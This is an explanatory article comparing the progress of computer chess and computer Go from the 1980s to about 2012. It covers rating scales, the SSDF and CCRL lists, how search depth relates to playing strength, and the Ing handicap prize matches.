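# How fast computer Go improved in the 1990s and 2000s, compared with computer chess

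## How playing strength is measured in Go and in chess

Between about 1985 and 2012, chess programs went from beating most club players to surpassing the world champion, while Go programs rose from the level of a human beginner to that of a strong amateur. The comparison people usually quote comes from Katja Grace's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Grace estimated that chess programs had improved by around fifty Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs by about one stone a year over three.

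Those two figures are in different units. Elo points measure how often one player beats another. A stone is a head start, an extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board before play begins. Stones don't convert to Elo points at a fixed rate, which is much of the reason the two histories are hard to compare.

### Go, its ranks and its handicaps

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. The standard board has 19 lines each way, but beginners often use a 9×9 board, and programmers have also used it as an easier test. Stones do not move, but a player who occupies every empty point next to an opposing group captures that group and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and the winner is the player with more territory, the empty points surrounded by that player's stones. Black has the advantage of moving first,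 so in an even game White receives a few extra points, called komi. Komi is usually 6½ or 7½ points today, and the half point rules out a draw.

Someone who has just learned the rules is about 30 kyu. Kyu numbers fall to 1 as a player improves. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur dan numbers then rise to about 7. Professionals have their own dan scale from 1 to 9, with much narrower steps. Three professional grades equal roughly one handicap stone.

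One amateur rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, so a 3-dan player who lets a 1-dan player place two stones first should win about half the games. A handicap of *n* stones is worth *n* − ½ stones, which matters when reading old matches. A free move is worth about 14 points, and komi is about half of that. In a "one-stone" handicap, Black moves first and White gets no komi, so the handicap is worth about 7 points, or half a stone. Each further stone adds about 14 points.

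Go ranks have no common standard. When the Online Go Server (OGS), a website for playing Go, recalibrated its ranks, its *2021 Rating and rank adjustments* (2021) included a projection that an OGS 1 dan would be about 0.7 stones weaker than a European 1 dan and about 0.8 stones stronger than an American one. That puts the European 1 dan about 1.5 stones above the American, equal to about a year and a half of progress at the rate Grace estimated for programs.

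### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that chess players use. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 0.57, a lead of 100 gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. At 400 points the odds are ten to one, as in the definition in Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. The number 400 is partly an accident of history. According to a set of course notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, and Elo wanted a gap of one class to mean a score of about 75 per cent.

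After each game, the system changes a player's rating by a constant times the difference between the actual score and the expected one. A player who keeps scoring as expected keeps the same rating. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would not change them. For the same reason, a rating of 2,400 on one list may not indicate the same strength as 2,400 on another if the two groups of players never meet.

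### Why a stone is not a fixed number of Elo points

A handicap stone is worth about 14 points on the board at any level of play, but it wins more extra games when the players are less erratic. Between two weak players, the lead may swing by far more than 14 points several times in a game, so blunders often outweigh a small edge in skill. Strong players make fewer and smaller mistakes over a game of some 240 moves, and the same edge decides the result much more often. Because Elo ratings are based on results, a rank near the top of the scale spans more Elo points.

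The rough numbers in circulation for the width of a Go rank come from an April 2020 forum exchange between gennan and moha, in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*. Dave de Vos, who posts as gennan, did the statistical work for the European Go Federation's rating commission. He estimated that a rank is about 50 Elo points wide near 10 kyu, about 100 near 1 dan and about 200 near 7 dan, using game results in the federation's database rather than the rating formula of the time.

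The federation has since changed the formula, so there is something to check his estimate against. Its scale runs at 100 rating points to a rank, with 10 kyu at 1100, 1 dan at 2100 and 7 dan at 2700. These are not Elo points, despite the resemblance. Under the revised system a player with rating r₁ who meets a player with rating r₂ has

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(B(r₂) − B(r₁))), with B(r) = −7 ln(3300 − r)

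De Vos posted these constants in 2020 in *EGF Rating System Commission Report 2020*, during a discussion between betterlife and gennan. Later in the same source, jlt and gennan discussed the change again, and de Vos reproduced a message of 5 April 2021 in which the federation's secretary announced that the new calculation was in force. The message does not include the formula, but the code in *skillratings 0.29.0* (Docs.rs), a software library that implements the European system, has the same constants.

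To get Elo widths, turn the expected score into odds. In the European formula the odds in favour of the first player are ((3300 − r₂)/(3300 − r₁))⁷. In the Elo formula they are 10^(d/400). Setting the two equal gives

d = 2800 × log₁₀((3300 − r₂)/(3300 − r₁))

From 10 kyu to 9 kyu, the fraction is 2200/2100 and *d* is 57. From 1 dan to 2 dan, the fraction is 1200/1100 and *d* is 106. From 7 dan to 8 dan, the fraction is 600/500 and *d* is 222.

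| Step | gennan's estimate from results | Revised formula (2021) | Earlier formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kyu to 9 kyu | about 50 | 57 | 116 |
| 1 dan to 2 dan | about 100 | 106 | 174 |
| 7 dan to 8 dan | about 200 | 222 | 248 |

The same analyst used the same database for the first two columns, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last column follows from the formula that the federation had used since 1998, which the European Go Database sets out. Under that formula, a player was expected to beat an opponent one rank stronger in 34 per cent of games at 10 kyu, 27 per cent at 1 dan and 19 per cent at 7 dan. Converting Go ranks to Elo this way would have given a kyu-level program about twice as many points per rank as the revised formula does.

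The revised formula is better supported. A participant in the revision explained in the forum thread *New EGF algorithm implemented* that the original curve was closer to a guess, since little data existed in 1996, whereas the commission fitted the new one to two decades of results. A critic in the same thread objected that players with wrong ratings would bias the fit. If weaker players win 20 per cent of games across some rating gap, but a fifth of those pairings are really between equals, the true figure for the other pairings is 12.5 per cent, and the real width is larger than the fitted one. The critic then simulated the ordinary fluctuation of ratings and found its effect negligible. He still thought that systematically misrated players could distort the results at large rating gaps, but he no longer expected this to matter much for the fit.

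The top of the scale is less certain than the middle. The commission's interim proposal, in the European Go Federation's *Rating System Commission* (2020), used slightly different constants, which give widths of 51, 99 and 233. In the same document, a 5 dan beats a player one grade stronger about 20 per cent of the time, while the revised formula gives 28 per cent.

Higher Go ranks span more Elo points than lower ones. The ten ranks from 10 kyu to 1 dan span about 740 Elo points, and the six from 1 dan to 7 dan span about 840. A program that gained one rank every year would therefore gain Elo points at an increasing rate.

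### Turning a handicap game into a rank

For much of the period, the best evidence of a Go program's strength was a handful of games against people who gave it a large handicap. Nick Wedd, who kept a public list of such games, converted the results to ranks so that he could plot them on one graph. He published his rules in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* on computer-go.info. He included only games that a leading program played on the full 19×19 board against a person of known rating, at a known handicap of less than 18 stones. He assumed that one amateur grade equals one handicap stone, that a stone is worth the same at every level, that a professional grade is a third of a stone, and that an *n*-stone handicap is worth *n* − ½. On this scale, a professional 1 dan is an amateur 6⅓ dan, and a professional 9 dan is an amateur 9 dan.

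His worked example comes from the end of 1997, when three young Taiwanese players training to become professionals each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. Wedd treated them as amateur 6 dans. Eleven ranks below 6 dan is 6 kyu (1 kyu comes directly below 1 dan), so he counted each trainee as a 6-kyu opponent. His half-stone rule, applied strictly, subtracts only 10½ ranks, which gives 5½ kyu. The error is small, but it equals half a year's progress at one stone a year.

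Two of the trainees lost and one won. Wedd concluded from each loss that Handtalk was slightly unlikely to be 7 kyu or weaker, and from the win that it was slightly unlikely to be 5 kyu or stronger. He was right to say "slightly", because under the revised European formula a 7 kyu wins about 41 per cent of even games against a 6 kyu, and an 8 kyu wins about a third.

His weakest assumption is probably that stones keep their value at very large handicaps. People seldom play with more than nine, so ordinary games offer little evidence that 11 stones make up for a difference of 11 ranks.

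### How a program's rating can mislead

A few games against people measure a program's strength only roughly, even when the handicap is right. Over 25 even games, the standard error of the score is 10 percentage points, or about 70 Elo points, which is more than one rank at 10 kyu. Most matches between people and Go programs were far shorter.

The opponents also change. Many programs of the period did not learn from their games, so they repeated their mistakes, and a person who found one could steer later games toward it. The program's results then got worse even though its code was the same. A result against someone who had never played the program tends to overstate its strength.

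Ratings also drift. The European Go Federation concluded that its points had lost value over time, enough that a 2 dan of 2000 would have become a 1 dan by 2020 without playing any worse. Ratings of programs drift too. Rémi Coulom (2021) reported in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot* that a much stronger version of his Go program, Crazy Stone, won almost every game against its three-year-old predecessor on a server where programs play one another, but still had the lower rating. He suspected that strong programs were losing on time to weak ones. When a colleague recalculated the list without those games, however, an older Crazy Stone still ranked above a newer one, which Coulom called completely wrong. In chess, Grace found that all the top programs on one list dropped by around 200 points at the same time, at the start of 2012. Because the older software still existed, she attributed the drop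 to a change of method.

A program's rating also depends on the computer it runs on, and the computers often changed. Grace notes that programs on KGS, an Internet Go server, could run on any machine, and that their owners tended to use better ones for important competitions. According to computer-go.info, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for its match of October 2015. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose SSDF list rates chess programs from games on stated hardware, moved to faster machines in 2008, and the average program gained 120 points. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, so the jump in the top rating reflects both better software and a better computer.

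### What a program does with a faster computer

Faster machines helped chess programs because those programs chose moves by looking ahead. The **game tree** contains every way a game can continue from a given position. Each legal move leads to a new position with its own legal moves.

A **ply** is one move by one player, and programmers measure the depth of a search in plies. A program that searches six plies deep considers three moves by each side.

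The **branching factor** is the number of legal moves in a typical position. In chess it is about 35, so there are about 1.5 million possible lines of play after two moves by each player. In Go it is much larger. Black has 361 possible first moves on an empty 19×19 board, compared with 20 for White at the start of a chess game.

No program can search the whole tree to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and evaluate the positions it has reached. It does this with an **evaluation function**, which scores each position without searching further. A crude one for chess adds up the values of the pieces on each side.

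**Alpha-beta search** is the standard way for a chess program to avoid examining most of the tree. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent take its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because the first move is already better. If the program tries the best moves first, the number of positions it must examine falls to roughly the square root of the full number. With 35 moves to a position, each extra ply then takes about six times as much computing. David Levy and Monroe Newborn, whom Grace cites, estimated the same factor for chess programs in 1991.

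## Chess programs from the 1960s to 2010: about fifty rating points a year

Computer speed repeatedly increased sixfold between the 1950s and the 2000s. As it did, the ratings of the best chess programs rose roughly linearly, by about 40 to 50 Elo points a year, depending on the machines and years included.

L. Stephen Coles made one of the early estimates of how fast chess programs improved in the 1994 Dr. Dobb's article *Computer Chess*. Coles's line for the best programs since 1950 rose 800 points in 20 years, or 40 a year, while the line for the best human players rose 2 a year. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a similar graph for *ROBOT* (1998), in which programs rose from 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or 46 a year.

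The early parts of both graphs are doubtful. AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, could not find the sources for either graph when it wrote *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Coles's graph also shows a machine rated above 1,000 points in about 1950, several years before the first complete chess program.

### The Swedish list

The evidence is much better from the mid-1980s, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association began its SSDF list. Its testers play programs against each other at a serious tournament pace, 40 moves in two hours, and connect two separate PCs for the purpose, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. By 2003 the list drew on over 90,000 games by 251 computers, as ChessBase, a chess software company, reported in *Shredder tops the computer rankings*. These are some of the programs that led it at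 the end of a year:

| Year | Leading program | Computer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 68000, 12 MHz | 1,827 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2,138 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2,306 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | K6-2, 450 MHz | 2,607 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | Athlon, 1,200 MHz | 2,709 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | Athlon, 1,200 MHz | 2,902 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon, 1,200 MHz | 2,935 |
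| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3,238 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 3,221 |

From 1985 to 2007 the leading rating rose by 1,108 points, or about fifty a year, the rate Grace reports. The rise averaged 62 points a year in the late 1980s, 34 in the early 1990s, 60 in the late 1990s and 47 from 2000 to 2007. If the count starts in 1984, when the leading rating was only 1,631, the average up to 2007 is 57 points a year.

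In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the same list. It assumed a linear trend and measured each jump in years of progress at the usual rate. It found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and one notable jump of four years, in 2008.

The published versions of this series are not independent. AI Impacts copied an online table of the year-end leaders without verifying it, and Grace used the same table. Our World in Data's *Computer Chess Elo Ratings* (2024) took its figures up to 2019 from a Chess.com video, whose makers relied mainly on the SSDF.

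The association also lowered its whole list several times to match human ratings. Chessprogramming Wiki's *SSDF* records reductions totalling roughly 180 points between 1985 and 1989, and another 100 in 2000. These reductions do not affect the trend if the older ratings were lowered too, as they apparently were in 2000. In the mid-1990s the list rated Chess Genius 3.0 above 2,400 on a 90 MHz Pentium, but the year-end table now shows only 2,306 for the 1995 leader on the same kind of computer. It is less clear whether the early reductions were applied to the 1985 figure. If none were, the real gain was about 59 points a year.

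### Deep Blue and the home computers

The SSDF list consists mostly of programs and chess computers that people could buy. Research machines with special hardware were much stronger. Coles put IBM's Deep Thought II at more than 2,550 points in 1993, when the list's leader had 2,235.

Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997. HIARCS 6.0, which led the SSDF list at the end of that year, had 2,418 points. Moravec's graph shows a machine above 2,700 in 1997, but six games are far too few to establish a rating. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, with a standard error of about 100. Deep Blue may well have been the weaker player, and AI Impacts also warns against inferring from the match that it had the higher rating.

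In 2006, Rybka 1.2 became the first program on an ordinary PC to pass the highest human rating, reaching 2,902 on the SSDF list against Kasparov's best of 2,851. The research machines and the home computers therefore belong on separate lines. A single line would make chess programs seem to get worse after 1997, because it would move from IBM's special hardware to a PC.

### Why speed bought strength

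Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, directly measured how much a chess program gains from searching deeper. In 1977 he and Joe Condon built Belle, a chess computer that by 1980 used special circuits to examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In the late 1970s Thompson had Belle play itself, with one side searching a ply deeper than the other.

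Each pairing played 20 games. The four-ply version scored 16 points against the three-ply version, and the five-ply version scored 14½ against the four-ply version. By the Elo formula, those are leads of 241 and 168 points, each with a standard error of up to about 100. Thompson then played all the versions from four to nine plies against each other. Grace, citing Levy and Newborn, reports that each extra ply added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that.

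An extra ply is worth so much because of tactics. Suppose a move loses a knight, but only on the fourth ply. A program that searches three plies plays the move, while one that searches four avoids it and can take advantage when its opponent plays it. Such chances come up often in a game, and losing one piece usually decides it. As both programs search deeper, they miss fewer of these tactics, so a further ply decides fewer games.

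Thompson's figure makes it possible to estimate how much of the trend came from faster computers. A sixfold speed-up is log₂ 6, or 2.58, doublings. If it buys one ply worth 200 points, then

points per doubling = 200 / 2.58 ≈ 77

If computers double in speed every 18 months, programs gain about 52 points a year (77 / 1.5). If the doubling takes 24 months, they gain about 39 (77 / 2). The observed rate was 50, so better software added either nothing or about 11 points a year.

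The same calculation also fits Moravec's longer series. He credited the rise mainly to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore, along with a handful of good ideas. Ten million is almost exactly six to the ninth power, which corresponds to nine plies. At 200 points each, they would account for 1,800 of the roughly 1,900 points the machines gained. Levy and Newborn made a similar argument for 1978 to 1989, but Grace found it implausible because it would require roughly zero software progress in eleven years.

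Thompson had already found smaller gains at higher levels, so it is a mistake to use 200 points per ply there. The leader of the SSDF list passed 2,000 in 1989, which puts most of the period from 1985 to 2007 above the range where that figure held. According to Coles's article in Dr. Dobb's, an extra ply adds up to 250 points for weaker programs but only about 100 beyond master level (2,200). At 100 points per ply, doubling a computer's speed adds 39 points, and faster computers add 19 to 26 points a year. That is about half the trend or a little less, and Grace's rough estimate is also about half.

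Later tests covered a much wider range of speeds. Houdini 3, a leading program of 2012, lost 303 rating points when it searched 2,000 positions a move instead of 4,000, but only 79 when it searched about two million instead of four million.

Later programs searched selectively, which also changed what a ply meant. They spent less time on moves that looked poor, so they could look further ahead at the risk of missing something. One contributor to *Computer Chess Strength*, a forum thread, estimated that an extra ply by then added about 50 points and often took less than twice the time. The extra depth gained from a faster computer depended on the software, so any split between hardware and software is approximate.

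### Better programs on the same computer

The SSDF list provides a fairly clean test of software progress from 2001 to 2007, because every year-end leader in that period ran on the same 1,200 MHz Athlon. The top rating rose from 2,709 to 2,935, or about 38 points a year.

CCRL, another rating list for chess programs, adjusts playing times to match a fixed computer. Grace used it to compare versions of Rybka on equivalent hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated 2,892, and Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102. She thought nearly all progress after 2006 had come in one jump, with Rybka 3 in 2008, and that there had been none since.

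CCRL ratings kept rising from 2008 to 2012, while the SSDF list was flat. A later compilation of CCRL ratings, rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, puts the best program on a single processor at 2,921 in 2006, 3,051 in 2008 and 3,162 in 2012. That is a gain of 40 points a year over the whole period and 28 a year after 2008. The SSDF list may have been flat because of the programs that led it. Deep Rybka 4 was still first there at the end of 2011 and 2012, when Houdini led CCRL.

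If anything, the CCRL figures understate the gains. When the list's ratings shifted in January 2024, the chess master Larry Kaufman suggested in the forum thread *CCRL rating list* (2024) that CCRL had changed how it treated draws. He said the old setting had made the gaps between ratings smaller than they would be in ordinary Elo ratings.

Individual programs improved by very different amounts from one version to the next. Karlsson (2010) reported in *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09* that, on the same computer, the latest Hiarcs was 88 points above its predecessor and the latest Naum was only 26 points above its own.

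### The jump of 2008

When Deep Rybka 3 and the faster Q6600 computer arrived together in 2008, the top SSDF rating rose by 303 points, as much as in the previous six years or more. The association later tested the program on the old Athlon as well, and the results in ChessBase's *Rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists* make it possible to separate the two:

| Program and computer | Rating | Gain |
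|---|---|---|
| Rybka 2.3.1 on the Athlon | 2,925 | |
| Deep Rybka 3 on the Athlon | 3,066 | 141 from the program |
| Deep Rybka 3 on the Q6600 | 3,227 | 161 from the computer |

Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the Athlon, so either gain could be wrong by 50 or 60 points. Other programs gained a similar amount from the new computer, 166 points for Fritz 11 and 130 for Deep Shredder 11.

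The hardware half of the jump is so large mainly because of the association's testing schedule. The top program had run on an Athlon since 2001, so the testers added about seven years of faster computers in one step. The 161 points from hardware average 23 a year over that period, which fits the 19 to 26 calculated above from Coles's figure. Software gained 226 points on the Athlon up to 2007 and another 141 with Deep Rybka 3, or about 52 a year. On these numbers, hardware supplied only about 30 per cent of the progress between 2001 and 2008.

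Rybka 3 was still an unusually large advance. Ratings on CCRL and a third list, CEGT, jumped at about the same time, though neither had changed its hardware. The CCRL single-processor gain was smaller, at 87 points. Rybka 3 also led its nearest rivals by about 200 points in Fischer random chess, according to *CCRL update (26th September 2008)*. That variant starts with the back-row pieces in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are of little use.

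The testers matched programs on the new computer, a Q6600, against programs on the old one, an Athlon. Deep Shredder 11 on a Q6600, for instance, beat Junior 10.1 on an Athlon by 32–8. These games put the two groups on a common scale, without which nobody could have measured what the new computer added. When the first Q6600 results appeared, a participant in the thread *SSDF results on a Quad 6600* complained that the testers were comparing unlike things.

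### Programs against programs, and against people

Rating lists measure the differences between programs well. On the SSDF list, Deep Rybka 3 was 142 points above Deep Fritz 11 and 163 above Zappa Mexico II, all on the Q6600. *CCRL 40/40 and Blitz Ratings updated (28th August 2009)* gives gaps of 136 and 162 in its ratings for four processors. The two lists agree closely, even though the testers worked separately and used different time limits.

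The absolute level of the ratings on such a list is arbitrary. CCRL once subtracted 100 points from every program because its ratings were higher than those on other lists. Users discussed the change in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*.

*How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (Ratko Tomic, 2000) argued that the SSDF list exaggerated the differences between programs, which subtracting the same number from every rating could not fix. Compared with human ratings, the top programs were rated too high and the bottom ones too low. Tomic thought this was because the programs all had much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, and the same weakness in strategy. When two of them meet, the one with better tactics keeps winning, and neither can punish the other's poor strategy. A strong human player can, so better tactics count for less against one.

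The association's corrections give a rough idea of the size of the effect. It matched the list to human ratings in 1989, and by 2000 ratings at the top had become about 100 points too high. In the year-end table, the leader gained 580 points between those two years, or 53 a year. If the table already applies the 2000 reduction to the older ratings, as the 1995 figure suggests, the gain relative to human ratings was closer to 480 points, or 44 a year. This estimate depends on the accuracy of both calibrations.

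Matches against people could in principle show how strong the programs were, but most were short. In December 1989 Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Thought II, beat the International Master David Levy 4–0. *ComputerChess History* treats the match as the end of an era. Levy's rating had once been 2,440. A player rated 100 points higher than his opponent would win four decisive games in a row about one time in six, so the result is compatible with a wide range of ratings for the machine.

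Ratings above those of the best human players are an even less certain guide to how a program would perform against humans. At 3,238 points, Deep Rybka 3 should have scored about 90 per cent against Kasparov at his peak, but that prediction relies on a calibration from 2000, when the leading program was rated 631 points lower.

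## Go programs from 1985 to 2000: the Ing handicap prizes

Go had no counterpart to the SSDF list before 2000. Programs played each other at a few tournaments a year and seldom played people under conditions comparable from year to year. The best series of results comes from the Ing Foundation of Taiwan, which offered prizes to programs that beat strong young players at progressively smaller handicaps. The winning handicap fell by six stones between 1991 and 1997 but had fallen no further by 2000. Other games from the same years suggest that the programs were much weaker than these results imply.

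### How a program chose a move

The leading programs of the 1990s included Mark Boon's Goliath, Chen Zhixing's HandTalk, Michael Reiss's Go4++ and David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go. Their programmers wrote most of the Go knowledge by hand. Programs of this kind worked through roughly the same steps on every turn.

The program first sorted the stones into groups. It grouped connected stones of one colour, because they live or die together, and also stones that did not touch but that the opponent would find hard to separate.

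It then ran small local searches. When a group had few empty points left around it, the program tried attacking moves and replies in that part of the board to see whether the attacker could capture the group. These searches considered only a few moves at each turn, so they could look quite far ahead, but they ignored the rest of the board.

Most groups were somewhere between about to be captured and completely safe. A group is permanently safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Few groups have two eyes by the middle of a game, so the program estimated their chances of survival using rules based on how much room they had to make eyes, whether they could escape, and how strong the nearby enemy stones were. It could then estimate territory by giving each empty point to the side that dominated the area.

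The program then proposed moves. Some came from a library of standard opening sequences and some from patterns, which are small arrangements of stones stored with a recommended reply. Boon published "A pattern matcher for Goliath", listed in *Computer Go References*, in 1990. Other moves came from general rules, such as defending a large group that had become weak. The program scored each proposed move, often by placing the stone and estimating territory and safety again, and played the one with the highest score.

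This took a lot of computing for each position. At its highest level, Many Faces typically needed 15 seconds for a move on a 66 MHz 486, and sometimes 40, according to the British Go Association's review, *Many Faces of Go, version 9.0*.

The balance between these kinds of knowledge changed over the period. Martin Müller, a computer scientist who wrote the Go program Explorer, compared three tournament games in *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000* (2001). The 1988 programs had little more than simple rules and patterns for surrounding territory and capturing stones. Goliath, Go Intellect and HandTalk then beat such programs by large margins because they were better at attacking and defending groups. Go4++ later won many games despite fighting rather poorly, by taking territory efficiently and giving up a few small groups. By 2000 Müller found it hard to tell the leading programs' styles apart.

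Hand-written knowledge could also fail without warning. The deciding game of the 1999 Ing tournament, between HandTalk's successor Goemate and Go4++, was close until Goemate made a retreat that Müller could explain only as a programming bug. Goemate lost more than 10 points with that move and the next few, and lost the game by 13.

### The prize matches

The foundation's annual tournament began in Taipei in 1985 and usually drew 10 to 18 programs. First prize in the later years was 200,000 Taiwanese dollars, or about US$7,000. The winning program then played three young players for a further prize. According to Fotland's website, Smart Games, the program had to win two of the three games, with one hour for all its moves and point penalties if it ran over.

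Only one program could win each of these prizes, after which the next prize required a smaller handicap and paid more. The prizes ranged from 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for a win with a 17-stone handicap to 40 million, about US$1.6 million, for beating a top professional in a seven-game match without a handicap. The offer expired in 2000.

Published versions of the list give different handicaps, probably because the foundation did not count them the Western way. Its "16 moves" meant that Black placed 16 stones and then took an ordinary first turn, which is a 17-stone handicap by the Western count. The figures below use the Western count. They come from Wedd's list of games on computer-go.info, except for the 1988 game, which comes from Müller, in *Computer Go Game Records*.

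| Year | Program | Opponents | Handicap | Program's wins | Prize (Taiwanese dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Codan | one player | 17 | 0 of 1 | |
| 1989 | Goliath | a 16-year-old 6 dan | 17 | 0 of 1 | |
| 1991 | Goliath | three young 5 dans | 17 | 3 of 3 | 100,000 |
| 1991 | Goliath | three young 5 dans | 15 | 0 of 3 | |
| 1993 | HandTalk | three 12-year-old 3 dans | 15 | 1 of 3 | |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | three top youth players | 15 | 0 of 3 | |
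| 1995 | HandTalk | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 15 | 2 of 3 | 150,000 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 13 | 2 of 3 | 200,000 |
| 1996 | HandTalk | three young players | 11 | 0 of 3 | |
| 1997 | HandTalk | three trainee professionals | 11 | 2 of 3 | 250,000 |
| 1998 | Many Faces | three trainee professionals | 9 | 0 of 3 | |
| 1999 | Go4++ | three trainee professionals | 9 | 0 of 3 | |
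| 2000 | Wulu | three trainee professionals | 9 | 0 of 3 | |

Codan may have lost in 1988 only because its author resigned by mistake. Müller suspects he forgot that Ing scoring gave Black 17 extra points for the handicap stones. At 14 points a stone, this rule added slightly more than one stone to a handicap of 17 and slightly less than one to a handicap of 11. It made every handicap more generous than it looks but had little effect on the trend.

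### Six stones in six years, or in nine

Programs won at a handicap of 17 stones in 1991 and 11 stones in 1997, a gain of six stones in six years, or one a year. Measured to the end of the prizes in 2000, the gain was six stones in nine years, or 0.67 a year. Grace described the series as "a bit under a stone per year, but jumpy".

The longer count is fairer, because the shorter one stops at the last success, but even the longer count may slightly overstate the programs' progress. If 11 stones had been a fair handicap for the programs of 1998 to 2000, the revised European rating formula predicts that they would have won about a third of their games at nine stones. They lost all nine games, which would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. That percentage is rough, because the formula describes even games between people. Still, either HandTalk was lucky to win at 11 stones in 1997, or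 the later programs did worse against the trainees than HandTalk would have done.

Three games say very little about whether a handicap is right. If a program has a probability *p* of winning each game, its chance of winning at least two out of three is

chance of the prize = *p*²(3 − 2*p*)

At a fair handicap, *p* is ½ and so is the chance of winning the prize. A program one stone too weak would win about 41 per cent of its games and 36 per cent of its matches. A program two stones too weak would win 32 per cent of its games and one match in four. Each prize stayed available until a program won it, so a program two stones too weak could try again the next year, and would have a 57 per cent chance of winning at least once in three years. HandTalk lost all three games at 11 stones in 1996 and won two of three a year later. Those results would not be very surprising even if it had not improved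 at all.

The handicaps on the prize list were two stones apart, so a program could improve by a whole stone without the record changing. With a little luck in the next match, two or three years of progress could then appear at once.

The record also jumped because the foundation tested whichever program had won that year's tournament. In 1994 three programs, including HandTalk, finished with five wins and one loss, and Go Intellect won on a tiebreak. It then lost all three games at 15 stones. The next year HandTalk won the tournament and took the prizes at both 15 and 13 stones, which moved the record by four stones. Some of that jump probably came from testing a different program, since Müller thought HandTalk had dominated computer Go since 1993.

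The opponents changed too. Wedd's introduction describes them in general as trainees of about amateur 6 dan, but he lists those of 1991 as 5 dans and those of 1993 as 3 dans. His table gives no ranks for the 1995 opponents, who were children of nine and ten. If they were a rank or two weaker than 6 dan, part of the jump in 1995 came from easier opponents.

Taking the ranks in the table at face value makes the early trend slightly steeper. On Wedd's scale, where an *n*-stone handicap counts as *n* − ½ ranks, Goliath's 1991 win against 5 dans puts it at about 12½ kyu, and HandTalk's 1997 win against 6 dans puts it at about 5½ kyu. The gain over those six years is seven ranks rather than six ranks, because the opponents were also one rank stronger. The 1993 match fits the trend less well, because HandTalk lost two of its three games to 3 dans who gave it 15 stones, which puts it no higher than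 Goliath in 1991.

### Wins giving 17 to 29 stones

Players outside the Ing prize matches beat the same programs while giving them far larger handicaps. Müller gave Many Faces 29 stones at the US Go Congress in August 1998 and won by six points, three months before the program won the Ing tournament.

Müller describes the game in *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (2001). He scattered stones around the board to look for weaknesses, and at first the program defended well. He then reduced one of its corner groups to a single eye. The program lost the group after spending too many moves trying to rescue it and attacking his stones in the centre. Later he killed another group that seemed to have two safe eye spaces, because he could exploit a connection between them. He thought most of the program's moves were reasonable. Its main mistake was to fight a stronger player on equal terms instead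 of giving up some of its enormous lead to play safely.

Janice Kim, a 1-dan professional, had already given HandTalk 25 stones at a conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and won by a few points. Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur of only 5 kyu, gave HandTalk 17 stones and Go++, the commercial version of Go4++, 20 stones, and won both games. Converting these handicaps to ranks in the same way as the Ing matches gives very different strengths:

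| Game | Human player's rank | Handicap | Winner | Rank implied for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ing prize match, HandTalk, 1997 | 6 dan | 11 | program, 2–1 | about 5½ kyu |
| Kim against HandTalk, 1997 | professional 1 dan | 25 | human | about 19 kyu or weaker |
| Gailly against HandTalk, 1998 | 5 kyu | 17 | human | 21½ kyu or weaker |
| Müller against Many Faces, 1998 | 6 dan | 29 | human | 23½ kyu or weaker |
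| Gailly against Go++, 1998 | 5 kyu | 20 | human | 24½ kyu or weaker |

The Ing result and the other games differ by 14 to 19 ranks, at least twice the six or seven ranks that programs gained in the Ing matches over the decade. HandTalk's results in Kim's game and in the prize match four months later differ by nearly 14 ranks.

The sources differ on several details. Müller calls himself a 6 dan, but computer-go.info lists him as a 5 dan, which would lower Many Faces to 24½ kyu. Müller also writes that Kim's game took place "a few weeks before" his own, in 1998, but his list of game records and Wedd's list both date it to the 1997 conference, which is more likely. Wedd gives Gailly's handicap against HandTalk as 17 stones in his table but 20 in his introduction to the same list. Wedd also says that his dates for Gailly's games may be too late.

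None of these corrections closes the gap, but the conversion itself is doubtful at such large handicaps. At 14 points a stone, Müller's 29 stones would have been worth 399 points, and the board has only 361. The last few stones must have added less than the earlier ones, so the program was probably stronger than 23½ kyu.

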